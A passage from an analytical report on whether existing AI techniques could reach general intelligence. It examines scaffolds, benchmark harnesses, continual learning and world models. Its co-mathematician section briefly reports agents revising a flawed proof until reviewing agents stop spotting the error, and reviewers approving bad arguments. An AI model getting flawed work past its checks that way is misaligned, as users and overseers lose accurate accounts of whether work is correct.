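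Novikov and colleagues tested the system on two tasks, removing one part at a time and giving each version the same computing budget. Performance fell when the model always received the original program instead of building on earlier results, when the prompt left out background information, and when they used only a small language model. They published curves but no numbers for each part, so the results show that the parts mattered but not precisely how much.

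Open versions of the system give a better idea of what combining techniques adds. *CodeEvolve* (2025) uses the same small model to compare a full evolutionary method with a simpler one and with repeated prompting from the same starting point. On the task of packing 32 circles into a square, only the full method beat AlphaEvolve's result. With 26 circles, the simpler method matched the full one but needed more than twice as many evaluations, so the extra components saved computation but didn't improve the result.

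The value of a part can also differ greatly between tasks. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) adds a component that searches the scientific literature for ideas. On a circle-packing task, evolution alone raised the score from 0.389 to 2.735, and adding the literature search raised it to 2.981. On a task of predicting the properties of molecules, evolution alone raised the score from 0.791 to 0.797, and adding the search raised it to 0.815. The search accounted for roughly a tenth of the total gain on the first task and three quarters on the second, so an ablation on only one of them would have given a misleading estimate of its value.

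AlphaEvolve comes closer than AlphaGo to being one system for many tasks. Without a new training run, Google used it to improve the scheduling of jobs in its data centres, which recovered 0.7% of the company's computing resources on average, and to speed up part of the training of its Gemini models. But *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes that the user typically provides the evaluator, and this can be a large part of the work. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Those experts are also a component of the system, so a test of the sufficiency claim would have to remove them too, which the published ablations don't do.

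### The AI co-mathematician

A system that checks its own work in ordinary language would not need a new evaluator for each problem. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system of this kind, which runs on commercially available Gemini models with no special training. A coordinating agent agrees on goals with the user and assigns each goal to another agent. That agent can have others search the literature, write code or attempt a proof, and it then writes a report. Other agents review the report, and the system can't mark the work complete until they all approve it.

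Epoch AI, a research institute, tested the system in May 2026 on Tier 4 of its FrontierMath benchmark, a set of research-level problems with answers that software can check. Epoch entered the problems itself, so the developers didn't see them. The system solved 23 of 48 problems, or 48%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which most of the system's agents run on, had scored 19%. The system solved three problems that no AI had solved before.

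Zheng and colleagues took this as evidence that their parallel investigations, enforced reviews and tools improve results. The increase is probably too large to be chance, but the comparison doesn't isolate those features. Gemini 3.1 Pro ran in Epoch's standard harness, which provides a Python interpreter and limits the number of tokens. The co-mathematician had its own tools, up to 48 hours per problem and no limit on tokens. It could also call Gemini Deep Think, a more powerful reasoning system, so the two setups didn't use the same models. To measure how much the organisation of the agents added, a fair control would give Gemini 3.1 Pro and Deep Think the same total budget and let them make many independent attempts.

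Individual problems give some evidence that the tools mattered. The co-mathematician turned a question about tilings into a logic puzzle and solved it with existing software, while the models on their own attempted a much harder theoretical argument. On another problem, it looked up the exact statement of a theorem, while the models tried to solve the problem without that theorem.

Replacing an evaluator with reviewing agents also creates new failures. Sometimes an agent can't repair a flawed argument and keeps revising it until the reviewers can no longer find the error. In other cases the agents never agree, and the reasoning gets worse with each round of revision. When the mathematician Marc Lackenby used the system to settle an open question about finite groups, a reviewing agent correctly rejected the first proof. The solution then depended on Lackenby, who saw how to fill the gap and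 told the system.

### One model, two harnesses

The clearest recent comparison tests the same model with two harnesses. On September 3, 2026, ARC Prize published results for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games. The model's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its own models.

OpenAI had reported the effect of these features about five weeks earlier, after its model GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on the same games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the poor result to two properties of the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from a record of its moves and some brief notes. It also dropped the oldest messages once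 the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI changed the settings so that the harness kept the reasoning and summarised long histories, which OpenAI calls compaction, instead of cutting them off. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output.

For Astra, ARC Prize ran both harnesses at every level of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference (points) |
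|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The two headline scores come from different effort levels, maximum for the first and high for the second. At equal effort, the difference ranges from about 36 to 80 points. The Provider Adapter runs cost less at every effort level, so extra computing doesn't explain the difference. At maximum effort, they cost about $17,000, compared with $26,000 for the Standard harness. Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter harness than at maximum effort in the Standard one, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

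This is strong evidence that a model needs to keep track of its own earlier work during a long task. But the Provider Adapter harness both keeps the reasoning and uses compaction, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The difference is large even at no reasoning effort, where there should be little reasoning to keep, which suggests that the handling of the history matters a good deal.

The comparison also doesn't show that combining techniques created a new ability. The better harness adds no search algorithm, second model or knowledge of the games. OpenAI trains its models to work with their past reasoning available, so the Standard harness takes away something that Astra learned to rely on. The difference therefore measures the harm of removing memory as much as the benefit of adding it. This supports the removable-limits argument, since Astra already had the ability and ordinary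 software was enough to bring it out. It only weakly supports the idea that combining different techniques makes a system more general.

The model itself also made a large difference. Many reports, including TNW's own coverage at launch, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, so using the same harness for both models reduces the gap from about 92 points to about 55. Good memory helped both models, but even with the better settings, Sol reached only 38.3% on the public games.

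The Provider Adapter score is more relevant to the sufficiency claim, because the claim allows any existing technique, including software that manages memory. OpenAI also uses the same two settings in its ordinary products and didn't invent them for these games, which is another reason to use this score. ARC Prize prefers the Standard harness for comparing models because every model gets the same simple interface, and it believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions.

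ARC Prize tried Astra in a third harness, called PRO-LONG, which let the model write and run code. Astra built its own tools for each game. In a maze with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, added rules for combat, modelled the guards' patrols, and wrote another program to compare its predictions with what happened. Astra assembled much of this combination itself, whereas people designed the combinations in AlphaGo and AlphaGeometry. This matters more for generality than the score does, because the same model could in principle assemble different parts for a different task. ARC Prize cautions that the results reflect the model and its tools together, and that its human testers had no such tools.

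### When a gain doesn't carry over

Developers can tune a scaffold to a benchmark without meaning to. Each time the system fails, they fix the cause and run it again, and eventually the scaffold contains a lot of knowledge about the test. Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, claims to have scored 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 with Claude Opus 5, a model that scored 30.16% on the official leaderboard. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, and 25 of the games are public, so a developer can study them while building a scaffold. The result shouldn't count for much until someone independent repeats it on hidden games. It would be better still to freeze the scaffold and also run it on something other than puzzle games.

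A more basic problem is that most of these systems depend on a reliable check. AlphaGo had the rules of Go, AlphaProof has Lean, and AlphaEvolve has the user's evaluator. The trend argument has the same problem with professional work, because no program can quickly decide whether a legal strategy is sound or whether a manager should hire a particular candidate. Novikov and colleagues say that tasks requiring manual experiments are outside AlphaEvolve's scope. Marcus suspects that Astra too will do best where answers are easy to verify, and he considers the robustness of its abilities the key unknown. The co-mathematician's reviewers could in principle read a report on any subject, but they sometimes approve bad arguments even in mathematics, where errors are easier to identify than in most fields. Advocates of the sufficiency claim have to explain how existing techniques would check work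 that has no formal standard of correctness.

A stronger model can also make a scaffold unnecessary. The co-mathematician's 48% was a record in May 2026. In September, OpenAI reported 98% for Astra on FrontierMath Tier 4. The scores aren't directly comparable, since Epoch had corrected the problem set in June and OpenAI's test wasn't a controlled comparison of a model with and without a scaffold. But when a model already scores 98% on a test, a scaffold can add at most two percentage points, even if it remains useful on harder problems.

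Scaffolds don't always become less useful as models improve. Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve improved with better language models, whereas its predecessor FunSearch had gained nothing from larger ones. A good evaluator stays useful because it provides information that the model doesn't have. Software that only prompts a model to check its work may stop helping once the model does so unprompted. Researchers should therefore repeat an ablation with each new model, on tasks hard enough to leave room for improvement. Whether an ability comes from the model or the scaffold doesn't affect the sufficiency claim, as long as existing techniques supply it, but it matters a great deal for a forecast, because anyone who adds an old scaffold's gain to a new model's score may count the same improvement twice.

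## Is learning after training the missing piece?

The better harness that raised Astra's score on puzzle games preserved the model's reasoning within a run, but the next run started from the same weights. Some critics see the lack of continual learning as the main obstacle to general intelligence. Continual learning is the ability to make lasting improvements from experience after training, without losing earlier skills.

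### The critics' claim

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, argued in a June essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) that learning after training is the missing piece. He had spent over a hundred hours building language model tools to clean up transcripts and choose clips, and he rated their work 5 out of 10. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing small things and thinking about what his audience liked. A model could pick up his taste after he rewrote a few of its paragraphs, but it lost this when the session ended. He compared instructing a model to teaching the saxophone by giving each student one attempt, then handing the next student written notes on what went wrong. He expected less than a quarter of white-collar employment to disappear if AI progress stopped.

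Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, made the same complaint in October 2025. He told Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that agents couldn't yet do an employee's work, partly because "you can't just tell them something and they'll remember it". He expected fixing this and their other weaknesses to take about a decade.

AAAI, a scientific society for AI research, convened a panel of 24 researchers that published its report in March 2025. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the panel said that current systems struggle with long-term planning, can't learn continuously, and lack episodic memory, the structured record that people keep of particular events.

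All this supports the claim that today's deployed models don't keep what they learn on the job, so they can't grow into a role as a person does. Anyone who claims a breakthrough is needed would also have to show that no existing technique, at any affordable scale, could make up for the gap. Patel said only that he saw no obvious way to fit continuous learning into current models. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does.

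How much the gap matters also depends on how general intelligence is defined. A system with this gap can't get a full score on the ten-ability test. It could still meet a definition that covers only "most" valuable work, if enough of that work requires little knowledge of a particular employer. It probably couldn't meet the LEAP definition, which uses professionals as the standard, because they usually know their clients and colleagues well.

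### Why new training damages old skills

The obvious remedy is to keep training the model on its experience at work. But learning something new can overwrite something old, because a neural network stores its skills in shared weights. Researchers described this problem, now called catastrophic forgetting, in 1989 (*Continual Learning Exam*, 2026).

A model with two weights can show how it happens. The model receives two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. In task A the input is (1, 1) and the right answer is 2. In task B the input is (1, 0) and the right answer is 3. Each training step changes each weight in proportion to that weight's effect on the error.

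| Stage | w₁ | w₂ | Answer to A (should be 2) | Answer to B (should be 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After training on A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| After further training on B alone | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| After further training on A and B together | 3 | −1 | 2 | 3 |

In task B the second input is 0, so w₂ doesn't affect the error and only w₁ changes. It rises to 3, which is right for B but makes the model wrong on A. Weights of 3 and −1 would solve both tasks, but nothing in the data for B indicates that w₂ should fall. Mixing old examples into the new training, which researchers call replay, supplies that information.

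Another remedy is to penalise changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. In this example, a separate penalty on each weight would stop w₁ somewhere between 1 and 3 and leave w₂ at 1, so both answers would be wrong. Task A stays correct only if the two weights move by equal amounts in opposite directions. Replay avoids this problem but requires the old data, which a company adapting someone else's model often doesn't have.

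In large language models, the damage is usually partial. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) lists earlier results on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, including one drop of about 2% and another of about 10%. Kotha and colleagues (2024), also cited there, concluded that further training distorts how a model identifies its task but doesn't erase the skill. If so, some skills that seem forgotten can be recovered.

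Some forgetting can also be prevented. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) finds that forgetting is concentrated in the output weights for tokens that rarely occur in the new training text. Raising one constant in the training algorithm, for the output weights only, removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting without harming new learning. Combined with replay, it removed 80% in one case. The largest model tested had 12 billion weights, which is small by current standards, and a good deal of forgetting remained. But the fix changes only one line of a standard algorithm, and the sufficiency claim allows for ordinary engineering of this kind.

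### Storing experience outside the weights

Developers can avoid the problem by leaving the weights alone. *Continual Learning Exam* describes a system by its weights θ and by everything it keeps outside them, s, such as notes, saved procedures and records of past work. Each new experience e can change either or both:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = U(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

With frozen weights, only s changes. If the improvement lasts, this is still continual learning, so critics can't dismiss written notes by definition.

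The simplest substitute for learning after training is a long input. Karpathy compared the input to working memory, and knowledge in the weights to a "hazy recollection" of something read a year ago. Patel calculated that the 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3 has about 0.07 bits of weight storage for each token it saw in training. Its working record of the current input takes up 320 kilobytes per token, about 35 million times as much. A model can therefore use its input far more precisely than its training data, but space is limited and the next session starts empty. Summaries save space by dropping detail. Patel found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would often undo an improvement they had made together because the summary had left out the reason for it.

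Retrieval gets around the length limit, but it finds only what somebody has written down. Its results also depend on the quality of the documents, and AAAI warns that a system searching the whole web may repeat satire as fact.

In *Learn2Play Bench*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) measured how much stored experience helps. They wrote 20 text games with hidden rules that models couldn't know from training. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted and hard work doesn't. Agents with frozen weights played each game five or ten times. The learning gain is the average score in the last two or three rounds minus the average in the first two or three, with scores scaled to make the games comparable.

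| Player | Learning gain |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, keeping nothing between rounds | +0.3 |
| Kimi K3, keeping full records | +16.9 |
| Claude Opus 5, keeping nothing between rounds | −5.1 |
| Claude Opus 5, keeping full records | +11.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | +27.1 |
| Best human player of each game | +21.6 |

This is good evidence that stored text can produce real learning, because the same models didn't improve without it. With the tools in Claude Code, Opus 5 gained more than the best of the 21 to 30 students who tried each game. The comparison is a little unfair to people, since Li and colleagues picked the best students by their highest score, not by their improvement. The students still led on highest score, 84.3 to 81.8.

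With Kimi K3, full records beat every method that condensed experience into lessons or procedures, which fits Patel's complaint about summaries. In one game, an agent using Opus 5 failed with one combination of ingredients, then added a rule to its own prompt that excluded many others, including one that would have worked. But with Opus 5, two of the condensing methods did about as well on average as full records. Full records are also practical only for short histories, such as ten rounds of a text game, because six months of office work would not fit into a prompt.

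Better models learn more from the same experience. When Li and colleagues changed the characters or layout between rounds but kept the rules, Claude Sonnet 5's average improvement per round fell from 4.90 to 2.23. For the stronger Opus 5, it fell only from 4.10 to 3.51. In a game about pleasing bosses, Opus 5 applied a rule it had learned from earlier bosses, while Sonnet 5 tested each new boss from scratch. Planning remained a separate weakness. In a game about hotel rooms, Opus 5 stated the relevant rules but assigned rooms so greedily that a later guest had nowhere safe to stay.

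*Continual Learning Exam* is closer to a real job. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 series of five assignments, each set in one role, with later assignments building on earlier ones. Agents kept their notes, but their weights stayed frozen. They had to pass each assignment to reach the next. Even with feedback and a second attempt, the best system, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 47.7% of the 600 assignments and finished 23.3% of the series.

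These scores can't show that the agent failed to learn, although they look that way. An agent with a constant 76% chance of passing any assignment it reached would pass about 47% of all assignments and complete the series about 25% of the time. The real figures are very close to these. The agent may have learned nothing, or just enough to keep up with assignments that were getting harder. A better test would give the same agent the fourth assignment twice, once with its notes from the first three and once without. The benchmark allows this because an agent can start at any level with the necessary files. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) takes a similar approach to machine-learning research, measuring how an agent's saved experience changes where it starts, what it tries and how well it does.

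Others can use written experience directly, which is an advantage over a person's memory. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), the stores of experience that agents had built up kept their value when a different model used them.

### Putting experience into the weights

Periodic fine-tuning (further training on new data) makes learning permanent, but it works best for facts and skills that many users share. To teach a model one employer's preferences, someone has to collect examples, decide which results are good, check for damage to other skills and run a separate version of the model. Patel's editors, by contrast, improved without anyone designing a training exercise for each part of their job.

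Test-time training shortens the delay by turning the system's current input into a small training exercise and updating the weights while the system is in use. TT-SI, one method Li and colleagues describe, generates practice examples from cases where the agent is uncertain and fine-tunes the agent on them. Test-time training contributes to continual learning only if the system keeps the changes, which brings back the risk of forgetting. Li and colleagues and *Continual Learning Exam* both froze the weights, so neither set of results measures how well test-time training works.

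A standard language model has two kinds of memory. Its record of the input changes with every token, while its weights stay fixed after training. In *Nested Learning* (November 2025), Google researchers proposed adding blocks of memory that update at various rates between these extremes. The faster blocks hold recent patterns, and the slower ones should protect older knowledge. The researchers built an experimental model, Hope, on this principle and also studied how to adapt a pretrained model. They tested the extra memory levels on tasks such as finding facts in long texts and answering questions about patient records. These are sensible first tests, but they are much closer to reading than to months of work.

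The label "nested learning" is weak evidence that a system learns after training. *Hallucination Mitigation with Agentic AI, Nested Learning, and AI Sustainability* (2026) describes a simple imitation of the idea, which keeps past prompts and answers in two stores and could reuse a stored answer for nearly half of 310 prompts. That saves computing, but it doesn't show that the system got better at anything.

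A scaled-up version of Nested Learning that solved continual learning would count as a breakthrough if "existing techniques" means those known by mid-2025, but as a success for existing techniques if it means those known by late 2026.

### Would notes and frequent retraining be enough?

A co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, replied to Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that developers could fine-tune models every week, and eventually every day, on data from real jobs. The co-author gave even odds of human-like learning on the job by the end of 2028. But this date depends on AI speeding up the discovery of better algorithms, so it is partly a forecast of new methods.

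Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, defended existing methods more directly in another reply. He thought people learn at work mostly by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, much as reinforcement learning does. Current systems judge their own work less reliably than people do and learn less from each example, but he considered these differences of degree that are shrinking. For Patel's podcast tasks, he expected fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning to be enough. He also thought that in most useful work, other weaknesses limit AI before weak on-the-job learning does.

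A rough calculation supports Greenblatt, at least on the amount of feedback. An editor who receives ten corrections a day, each 100 words long, accumulates about 125,000 words in six months. Several current models accept that much in one input. But the drafts and videos that the corrections refer to would not fit, and the agent would still have to draw the right lesson from each correction.

Patel (2025) raised a different objection in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He argued that if a human-like learner were close, laboratories would have little reason to train so many skills into models in advance. This is weak evidence about what is possible, because a company may train those skills now just to sell a better product this year.

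AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* calls continual learning one of the two largest remaining challenges, but a tractable one. Karpathy also called the problems tractable while predicting a decade of work, so we can't tell from that word whether a new method is needed. Scott Alexander allows that one might be. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, one of his reasons for later dates is a memory bottleneck that "hackish scratchpads can't compensate for".

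The critics are right about deployed models, but they haven't shown that the remedy requires a breakthrough. Their opponents have evidence of learning over ten rounds of a game, but not over months in a job. A six-month trial could decide between them. An agent would do one job outside programming, such as Patel's video editing, and could keep notes and be retrained on records of that job. No newer model would replace its original one, since improvement from a new release could be mistaken for learning. A second copy would work without notes or retraining, and several people new to the role would do the same job. Judges would compare work from the first and sixth months without knowing who had produced it, and tests on unrelated tasks would show whether the agent had forgotten other skills.

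If the agent improved as much as the new employees in several unrelated jobs, continual learning would no longer count as a missing piece. If it stopped improving after a few weeks while the employees kept getting better, and neither more notes nor more frequent retraining helped, the case that a breakthrough is needed would be much stronger.

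## Are world models, causal reasoning and symbols the missing piece?

Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus object to what language models learn during training, whereas critics who emphasise continual learning object to what happens after it ends. LeCun believes that predicting text can't produce a good world model, which is an internal model that predicts what will happen next, including what an action would change. Marcus believes that neural networks need explicit symbols and rules. Even if one of them is right, the claim that existing techniques are sufficient fails only if none of those techniques can supply what he says is missing.

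### LeCun's case against predicting text

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks. He left Meta in late 2025 and founded AMI Labs, which develops world models. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he considers language models a dead end. He still wants networks to learn by prediction, but from video and other sensory data.

One of his arguments is that a young child takes in more data through sight than a language model gets from its training text. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly 2 megabytes per second, for a total of about 10¹⁴ bytes. Ten trillion tokens of training text, at two bytes each, come to 2 × 10¹³ bytes. This comparison exaggerates the advantage of vision, because what we see usually changes very little from one moment to the next. People born blind also grow up intelligent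 without any of this visual data.

LeCun also argues against predicting the pixels of a video, because much of the detail is unpredictable. A language model can give a probability to every possible next token because its vocabulary is limited, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a video. Most differences between frames, such as the exact position of each leaf on a tree, don't matter anyway. He called pixel prediction a false problem in a September 2026 talk, reported in 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*.

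### Joint-embedding prediction

In 2022 LeCun proposed an alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). It predicts an abstract description of the missing part of a scene instead of the pixels. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, used it to train a model on more than a million hours of internet video:

1. Cut a clip into small patches and hide some of them.
2. Use an encoder network to turn the visible patches into lists of numbers, called embeddings.
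3. Give these embeddings to a predictor network, along with the positions of the hidden patches, and have it predict the embeddings of the hidden patches.
4. Run a second copy of the encoder on the whole clip to get the target embeddings.
5. Adjust the first encoder and the predictor to bring the predictions closer to the targets.

If x is the clip with patches hidden, y the whole clip and m the hidden positions, training minimises

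‖P(E(x), m) − Ē(y)‖₁

where P is the predictor, E the encoder, Ē its second copy, and the bars mean the sum of absolute differences. The encoder could cheat by giving every clip the same embedding, which would make the error zero. To prevent this, the second copy's weights follow a slow moving average of the first encoder's, and training doesn't adjust them directly. The encoder can then leave out details that nobody could predict and keep those that help with prediction, such as the path of a moving object.

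This model can fill in missing parts of a video, but it can't predict what an action would change. Assran and colleagues therefore froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, together with records of the arm's movements. They then showed the system a picture of the goal. The system sampled 800 possible moves, predicted the embedding that each would lead to, and concentrated the next round of samples around the moves that came closest to the goal. After ten rounds it made the best move, observed the result and started again. Each move took about 16 seconds to plan.

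They tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that didn't appear in the training data, with ten trials per task in each. They compared it with Octo, a model that learns to imitate demonstrations.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

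Cosmos, a model that generates video, was also tested in one of the laboratories. It needed four minutes to plan each move and never completed a pick-and-place task. This favours LeCun's view that predicting every visual detail is wasteful, although the two models also differed in training data and design, not only in what they predicted.

These are good results for so little robot data, but each percentage comes from only 20 trials, so a score of 65% has a margin of error of about 20 points. People also did much of the planning. For the pick-and-place tasks, they supplied two intermediate pictures, one with the object in the gripper and one with it near its destination. In the comparison with Cosmos, the system looked only one move ahead. Assran and colleagues acknowledge that as plans get longer, prediction errors build up and the number of possible plans grows exponentially. They also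 had to try several camera positions before finding one that worked.

They then connected the encoder to a language model, and the combination got the best results of any model its size on several video question-answering tests. JEPA is published and already works with language models, so it belongs on any 2026 list of existing techniques. If combining the two produced general intelligence, LeCun would be right that text alone is not enough, but the claim that existing techniques suffice would still be true.

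### What his company has shown

AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the investment, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* reported that the company then had neither a product nor a research result of its own. In September its vice-president for world models said it was still in a "research and building phase" and wouldn't discuss products, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). The public evidence from 2026 is mainly papers LeCun wrote with university researchers.

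Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026) describes a paper by David Klindt, LeCun and Randall Balestriero about LeJEPA, a newer version of the architecture. They proved that LeJEPA can recover the real variables behind its input, such as an object's position and speed, if those variables follow a bell curve and the training data cover the possibilities evenly. In tests on a simulated two-jointed arm with evenly spread data, the recovered variables explained about 95% of the variation in the true joint angles. When the data came from an arm pursuing goals, they explained at most 50%. That is a serious limitation, because people and robots spend most of their time pursuing goals. A second paper from the group, published the same week, found that current world models are brittle.

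NYU CDS's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026) describes another of LeCun's projects, a world model that adjusts during planning when, for example, an object weighs less than expected. None of this work tests whether a JEPA system, LeCun's proposed remedy, can do a wide range of human tasks better than a system built around a language model.

### Does intelligence need a body?

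Some researchers think watching isn't enough either, and that a system has to act in the world and sense the results to understand it (the argument from embodiment). Eric Xing's institute in Abu Dhabi released a rival world model, PAN 2, in November. WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026) reports that Xing compared learning from text to learning to swim from theory alone.

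A 1963 experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein supports this for animals. They raised pairs of kittens that saw almost the same things, but one kitten in each pair walked while the other rode in a basket that the first one moved. The kittens that rode failed simple tests, such as putting out a paw before reaching a surface.

V-JEPA 2 suggests that, at least for simple movements, a machine can learn much of what it needs by watching and then add a little experience of acting. A system can also learn the effects of its actions without a body, as a coding agent does when it runs a program and reads the error message. The argument is therefore strongest for definitions that include physical work, such as HLMI and FAOL, and much weaker for LEAP's.

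### Marcus's case for symbols

Marcus set out his position in *The Algebraic Mind* (2001). A rule such as "the output equals the input" contains a variable. Someone who knows the rule can apply it to any value, including one they have never seen. Marcus showed that a simple network can copy every example in its training data without learning this rule.

Suppose such a network learns to copy binary numbers that all end in 0, such as 0110 and 1010. A person would expect it to copy 0111 correctly, but it outputs 0110 because it has learned that the last digit is always 0. The last input was never active during training, so the weight that should carry a 1 from that input to the last output never changed.

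Infants seem to do better. In 1999 Marcus and colleagues played seven-month-olds two minutes of made-up sentences with a fixed pattern, such as "ga ti ga". The infants could then tell sentences with that pattern from sentences with a different one, even though all the syllables were new. Marcus concluded that they had learned a rule with variables.

Modern language models handle this example well, because a transformer can copy anything from earlier in its input. Marcus maintains that they still lack reliable rules for harder tasks. He proposes a neurosymbolic hybrid, which joins a neural network to software that applies rules to explicit symbols. For example, a model that multiplies two 12-digit numbers by predicting the digits may give a plausible but wrong answer, but it can instead write and run a one-line program that applies a rule that works for all numbers. A network can also propose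 steps for a symbolic program to check or build on, as in AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry.

All these parts exist, so Marcus's remedy is itself a combination of existing techniques, unless the hybrid also needs something not yet invented. In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), he asked not only for a hybrid design but also for large stores of knowledge and detailed models of situations. It is less clear that existing methods can build and maintain that knowledge and those models at the necessary scale.

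### Seeing, doing and imagining otherwise

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, distinguishes three kinds of questions about cause. Suppose 50 of a company's 100 salespeople use a new program. Of those 50, 40 meet their target, compared with 10 of the other 50.

**Seeing.** Do people who use the program meet their target more often? The records are enough to answer this. They show that 80% of users do, compared with 20% of non-users.

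**Doing.** What would happen if the company gave the program to everyone? If the program causes the success, 80% would meet the target. If diligent people both choose the program and sell more, the figure would stay at 50%. The records look the same in both cases, so collecting more of them wouldn't show which explanation is right, but a trial that assigned the program at random would.

**Imagining otherwise.** Ana used the program and met her target. Even a perfect trial may not show whether she would have missed it without the program. Suppose the trial confirms the figures of 80% and 20%. Either of the following populations would produce that result.

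| Effect of the program | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Meets the target either way | 20% | 0% |
| Meets it only with the program | 60% | 80% |
| Meets it only without the program | 0% | 20% |
| Misses it either way | 20% | 0% |

The chance that Ana would have missed her target without the program is 75% (60/80) in population A and 100% in population B.

A model that learns only from passive video or text has the same problem predicting the effects of actions. More data of the same kind may never show which of two causal explanations is right. Language models can partly get around this because their training text includes reports of experiments and statements about causes, and agents can run their own tests. Richens and Everitt (2024) note in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that language models do very well on tests of causal reasoning, but that researchers disagree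 about whether they really reason about causes.

LeCun has also worked on predicting what would have happened if a different action had been taken. Infobae's *Más allá de ChatGPT* (2026) describes a November paper in which Balestriero, LeCun and Kerda Varaku consider a boat that an unknown current has pushed off course. They proved that a world model trained only on what actually happened can't by itself determine where the boat would have gone on another heading in the same current, however much data it has. But the boat's actual path contains information about the current. By combining this with the model's predictions for different actions, they raised the share of variation that the predictions explained in four physics simulators from 38–46% to 86–96%. The calculation works only under certain conditions, but it needs no retraining, so a weakness in principle can sometimes be fixed without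 a new kind of model.

### Must a general agent contain a world model?

LeCun wants to design world models deliberately, but a system might also learn one as a by-product of becoming good at many tasks. Richens and Everitt proved that if an agent makes nearly optimal decisions after a wide range of changes to its environment, its decisions contain an approximate causal model of that environment. In their example, a doctor moves to a ward where the patients have received an unfamiliar treatment. To keep making good decisions without experimenting, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how those diseases cause symptoms.

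The method in the proof is to find the points at which the agent's decision would switch under many different changes to its environment. Those points show which variables cause which others and how strongly. The theorem assumes that the agent copes with changes to every relevant variable and that its decisions don't affect the environment, as when it classifies an image. It also makes an exception for rare, finely balanced environments in which the method fails.

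Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a related theorem for agents whose actions do change the environment. Let P be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. Suppose an agent can pursue any goal made up of at most n sub-goals in sequence, and its chance of success is always at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. Then anyone who can see the agent's choices can calculate an estimate P̂ that satisfies

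|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Suppose a robot has to push a door 50 times. Each push opens it with probability 0.7, after which it swings shut. The robot can aim for "at most k openings" or "more than k", and its first action shows which it has chosen. A competent robot chooses "more than 20" when k is 20 and "at most 45" when k is 45. It switches at about k = 35, which gives an estimated probability of 35/50, or 0.7. This goal has 101 sub-goals, two for each push and one for the first choice. With δ = 0.1, the formula limits the error to about 0.07. Even if the robot achieves only half the best possible success rate, the limit is about 0.09.

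Richens and colleagues assumed an agent that doesn't act at random, in an environment with fixed probabilities and a finite number of states, all visible to the agent and reachable from one another. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that act at random or can't see everything. The theorem doesn't apply to agents with only immediate goals, which Richens and colleagues proved don't need a world model.

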